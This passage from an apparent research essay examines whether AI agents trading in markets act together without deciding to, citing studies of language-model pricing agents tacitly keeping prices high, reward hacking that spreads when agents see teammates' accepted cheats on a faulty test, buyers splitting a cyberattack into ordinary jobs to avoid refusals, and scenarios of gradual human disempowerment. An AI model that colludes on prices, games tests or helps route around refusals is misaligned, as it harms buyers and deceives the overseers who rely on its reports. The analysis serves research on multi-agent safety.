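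Having a committee set a reward that guides agents' trades can greatly reduce the coordination needed. If the committee sets the reward once every 100 days and agents make 10,000 trades a day, one decision guides a million trades. The reduction is largest when the goal is stable and easy to measure. Many public goals are neither, and mission-oriented policies in human economies have yet to succeed in many of the areas where governments and researchers proposed them. Critics cited by Tomašev and colleagues say that such policies oversimplify problems, favour particular industries and can harm other goals.

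Agents may also find ways to earn the reward without serving the goal. An agent could switch on unneeded equipment early in the evening and then collect credits for switching it off. To stop this quickly, the university would have to reconvene its committee or let one person change the rules, and that person's order would also be a collective decision.

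## Whether a market lets AI agents act together without deciding to

When a university pays agents to move electricity use to the night, many machines change their schedules at once, although the agents never discuss it. Whether they are acting in concert depends on what the phrase means. It can mean at least three things:

- **Following a shared signal.** Chips fail, the price of a GPU-hour rises from 1 to 1.5, and every agent buys less.
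- **Producing a joint outcome.** One agent writes payment code, another sells a security check and a third rents out a server. Together they produce a working payment system, though each of them only wanted to earn credits.
- **Pursuing a group aim.** A company sets out to enter a new market and keeps trying when staff leave or its first plan fails.

Behaviour alone may not show which of these is happening. The philosopher John Searle imagined people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, and dancers who make exactly the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. The difference would become visible if someone tripped, because the other dancers might adjust to save the performance, while the other runners would have no particular reason to change course.

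### Why a market is not a group agent

Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that a market has no group aim. A household or firm is an economy in the strict sense because it follows one plan to divide its means among ranked ends. A market connects many such economies and "serves no such single order of ends". Hayek called it a "catallaxy", from a Greek word for exchanging. Buyers and sellers don't have to agree on what a trade is for, and a seller may even help achieve something it would disapprove of. Hayek considered this a great merit because it lets people with different aims be useful to one another. He thought the wish to share a purpose was an instinct inherited from tribal life, one that still helps small groups act together in a sudden emergency.

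In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that to be an agent, a group must have states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it wants the world to be, and the ability to act on both. List (2021) gives corporations, courts and states as examples of such groups.

The group's beliefs also have to be consistent with each other, which voting does not guarantee. Suppose three agents vote on whether to switch a payment system to a new database. All agree that they should switch only if the tests pass and a backup exists.

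| | Do the tests pass? | Is there a backup? | Should we switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. A group agent needs a procedure for resolving this, such as voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third.

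Markets resolve some contradictions without any such procedure. Suppose agents trade shares that each pay 1 credit if a claim is true. Shares in "the tests pass" and "a backup exists" cost 0.9 credits each, while a share in both being true costs only 0.5. A trader can sell one share in each claim for a total of 1.8 credits and buy the combined share for 0.5. Whichever claims turn out to be true, the trader owes at most 1 credit on balance, so it makes at least 0.3 credits. These trades push the prices toward consistency, so a market's prices can come close to representing a consistent set of beliefs.

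A market doesn't have aims in the same way. In the earlier model with logarithms, the agents' purchases maximised a weighted sum of their benefits, so an observer could say the market was pursuing that sum. But if each agent has a fixed budget, its weight is the number of credits it can spend. If one agent gets three times as many credits, the supposed aim changes even though no one has reconsidered it. Hayek noted a related circularity, in which demand depends on incomes, which in turn depend on the market.

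Sharing an intention requires less than forming a group agent. Bratman's *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) discusses small groups that act together with nobody in charge, such as two people singing a duet. Roughly, his theory requires each of them to intend that they sing it together and to fit their plans to the other's, and both must know this. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert emphasises commitment instead. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* explains, partners who have agreed to do something together may rebuke one another for not doing their part.

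An agent that orders a security check and the agent that sells it have this kind of commitment, since the buyer can complain if no report arrives. But 1,000 agents bidding for GPU-hours owe each other nothing. If one stops bidding, the rest get their hours more cheaply. A market contains many agreements between pairs of agents, but these don't create a commitment among all its members.

### Capability without a common aim

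People who worry about powerful AI, or hope to use it, may care more about what a group of agents can do than about whether it has intentions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "collective superintelligence", a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. It would be best at problems whose parts can be solved separately. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a limited task, than from a single agent.

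Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent is that capable. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, producing a financial report that none of them could write alone.

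Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways to organise a patchwork. Agents could form group agents, such as fully automated firms, or interact as people do in financial markets, where prices combine many self-interested decisions. In a market, AGI would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, so it might arrive without anyone noticing. To detect it, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that work together closely. How quickly AGI arrived would depend partly on transaction costs. If common standards made hiring another agent almost free, the network could become much more complex before safety measures were ready.

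So far there is little evidence that markets produce such abilities. Economy of Minds, for example, only slightly outperformed a single agent on finance questions. Single models have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. General ability may therefore appear in one model before it appears in a market, though a very capable model could still buy data or access it lacks.

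A capable market would also need something to direct its abilities. This could be a buyer with a goal, or an interest that many agents happen to share, such as higher prices.

### High prices that nobody agreed on

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. It is a good test of whether agents can act together without a collective decision, because the sellers gain as a group even though each could gain more, at least briefly, by undercutting the others.

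In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller could gain by changing only its own price, and each earned 0.08 a round. At the monopoly price of 2.05, which maximised their joint profit, each earned 0.20. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34.

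Suppose the others would respond by charging the competitive price forever. The seller that cut its price would gain 0.14 once, then lose 0.12 in every later round. Let δ be the value of next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price high is better if

0.12 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.14

which means that δ must be at least 0.54. Sellers that care enough about the future can therefore keep prices high merely by expecting one another to retaliate.

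In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to coordinate without deciding to. Two programs set prices by trial and error, with no information except the results. They settled above the competitive price, and punished price cuts before returning to high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), repeated the experiment with agents running on GPT-4. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination, and quickly arrived at high prices. Text analysis of their written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) emphasises the GPT-4 experiment's finding that small changes in the prompt could substantially affect how high prices went.

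Even small models can learn to collude. In the experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents using a 7-billion-parameter model learned to do so over 300 rounds, even though they had initially been led to expect roughly competitive prices.

Lee tested whether this also happens when sellers use different models. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw the prices of the last 20 rounds and their own sales and profits, and wrote themselves a short plan after each round. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, using the cheapest current models from four companies with reasoning set as low as possible. In the table, 0% means the sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned the monopoly profit.

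| Sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The Claude sellers usually settled on a price within 10 to 15 rounds. The GPT sellers mostly drifted above the monopoly price and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing. Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers, since Gemini and Claude together came closest to the monopoly profit.

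The sellers seem to have had no joint plan. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of exactly 3.00, and in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed there. Each seller then earned less than half the competitive profit, although the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A cartel that could hold a meeting would have cut the price to about 2.05, but these sellers had all followed the same signal to 3.00 and had no procedure for changing the price together.

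There was also little retaliation. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude agents 18% of the time. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and earned more, while Gemini kept its price up. The high prices seem to have come more from high opening offers and a reluctance to change them than from a threat of retaliation.

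Collusion should be harder with more sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers that valued future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five only 3%. When one of two sellers cared only about immediate profit, the increase was 10%, and when one could see less market data than the other, it was 7%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

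A market with 1,000 interchangeable sellers would therefore probably be safe from this kind of collusion. But it may contain many smaller markets, such as one for a type of security check that only three agents can perform.

The way a developer connects a model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each one, moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another. This is another reason for an operator to hide individual offers from competing agents.

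Competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion, and these agents never made one, so Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion". Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at conduct, because they can't observe an executive's reasoning any better than a model's. The harm to buyers is the same with or without an agreement. The missing agreement is central to the question of coordination, because a few sellers reached a joint outcome within a dozen or so rounds without collectively deciding to.

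It is unclear whether telling agents not to collude is enough to stop them. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested firms run by language models that could divide two products between them. According to Lee, a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. But Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions did influence GPT-5-mini.

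### Cheating that spreads without prices

Agents can also start behaving alike because they see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The agents had no money, so prices played no part.

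In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the record still showed agents code that would pass the test, and 34% of those that saw these cheats also cheated.

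Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 11% cheated in the first round after the cheat appeared, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated reached only 12%.

Copying a visible cheat coordinates agents faster and less selectively than the process Hayek had in mind. When the price of tin rises, manufacturers use less of it, but each has to work out how. Agents that see another agent cheat can copy its method whether or not it suits their situation. The cheating agents had no shared aim either. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents Vaid counted cheated.

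Results also differed greatly between models. Most of these experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model did worse than a GPT model in another experiment, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

A market that pays whenever the tests pass would reward agents that cheat, even with sealed bids and private deliveries. But that privacy would keep other agents from seeing how the cheating was done, which they could see in a shared record. It would also keep them from learning from one another's honest work, so the operator would have to weigh the two effects.

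### Buying concerted action

A rich buyer can direct part of a market towards its own goal in a single round of bids. Suppose three agents spend their full budgets of 2, 4 and 6 credits on 12 GPU-hours, which the Kelly rule divides in proportion to spending. If a new buyer spends 12 credits, it gets half the hours and the price doubles to 2 credits per hour. To get 90% of the hours, it has to spend 108 credits, nine times as much as the others combined, and the price rises to 10.

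A bounty buys work instead of computing time. Suppose 1,000 agents earn between 0 and 10 credits an hour in their current jobs, with their earnings spread evenly across that range. An offer of 3 credits an hour attracts about 300 agents and costs about 900 credits an hour. An offer of 6 attracts about 600 and costs about 3,600, so attracting twice as many agents costs four times as much.

Agents whose model calls take two seconds could accept a buyer's job within seconds, if their owners let them drop what they were doing. Useful work would take longer to start, because someone has to divide the job first. If the buyer instead offers a prize for the first good result, hundreds of agents may do the same work and only one will be paid.

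A bounty can be designed so that searchers recruit each other, as a contest in 2009 showed. The American defence research agency DARPA offered $40,000 to the first team to locate ten red balloons across the United States. A team from MIT promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to the person who had recruited that recruiter, and so on. The payments for each balloon could never total more than $4,000, so the prize would cover all ten. The team recruited about 4,400 people in the day and a half before the contest and found every balloon in under nine hours. AI agents could pass on such an offer much faster, though a search in the physical world would still take time.

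The participants achieved the result together, but DARPA and the team set the goal. The participants never had to vote on it, and anyone could ignore the offer. If the money had run out, most would have had little reason to continue, whereas a group agent would have looked for another way to reach its goal. With a bounty, one buyer chooses the goal and each participant decides whether to accept the offer, so the participants don't need to make a collective decision. In a mission economy, the buyer's decision may come from a vote.

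An AI agent may refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a buyer can split the attack into ordinary-looking jobs and buy each from a different seller. Hayek valued markets partly because sellers don't need to know which ends they serve, but here their ignorance lets the buyer avoid a refusal. A market operator could look for suspicious combinations of purchases, but it would need to link orders placed under different names.

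Few buyers today could afford to redirect a large market. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI may change this, because once many people can analyse the same public information, the main limit on profiting from it becomes access to capital. Investors might then do best by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI agents control it. If this prediction is right, a market with thousands of owners could depend on a handful of spending decisions.

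### Drift that nobody chooses

A market could also move away from human interests without a rich buyer or a conspiracy steering it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, includes a story in which companies automate their management because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. Goods are cheap and plentiful for a while, so regulators find it hard to show any harm. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

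In another version, engineering jobs are automated first, but the ending is the same. Critch compares such processes to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Stopping one company would not stop the process, because competition would push another to take its place. Still, he prefers not to call the process an agent, because the term would confuse more than it would help.

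*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains what people would lose if AI replaced their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of its income goes to workers. Companies serve people largely because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did that work instead, workers would receive a smaller share of income, and companies would have less reason to serve them. People might still become richer but lose influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities could become unaffordable.

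The most direct reply is that companies and agents have owners. If an AI manager does what its shareholders want, its profits still go to people, who can spend them on food, homes or anything else. Competition keeps any one company from charging too much, and no one person can direct everything because ownership is dispersed. Critch's story therefore requires something to break the connection between owners and their agents.

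Competition itself might lead AI agents to act together without deciding to. Suppose a board reviews its AI manager's plans every week, and each review delays decisions by a day. If rivals drop their reviews and win customers by acting sooner, the board may drop its own, even if all the boards would prefer to keep them. Having more competitors and more owners protects against a monopoly but not against this kind of race, because it would make an agreement to keep the reviews harder to reach.

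Controlling agents' budgets is a stronger safeguard. If agents can spend only what people allocate to them and must return any surplus, they can't build up wealth for purposes of their own. Suppose instead that a fund run by AI agents, with no human beneficiaries, owns 1% of all wealth. It reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while people spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows by 3%. The fund would own half of all wealth after about 240 years. In a much faster economy, with growth rates of 50% and 30%, it would reach half in 32 years.

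An annual tax of about 2% on the fund's wealth would remove its advantage in the slow case, and a tax of about 13% would do so in the fast case. *How to Count AIs* points out that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute income. Taxes may damage AI systems' incentives less than people's, because AI systems may have no leisure to choose over work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for assuming that people never challenge the AI systems around them.

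The main disagreement is about whether these powers will last. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that as AI stops depending on people, the gains from trading with them shrink to zero, so trade alone can't protect them. It accepts that laws would protect people if they still applied after people had lost their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that laws will keep protecting people automatically, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence governments. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

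People would also need to notice the drift in time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows quickly while its real usefulness collapses, because nobody pays enough to check what agents produce. Vaid's agents did something similar on a small scale when they submitted incorrect code that passed the tests. If prices and profits reflect only the tests, owners could formally control every budget and still approve spending that doesn't benefit them.
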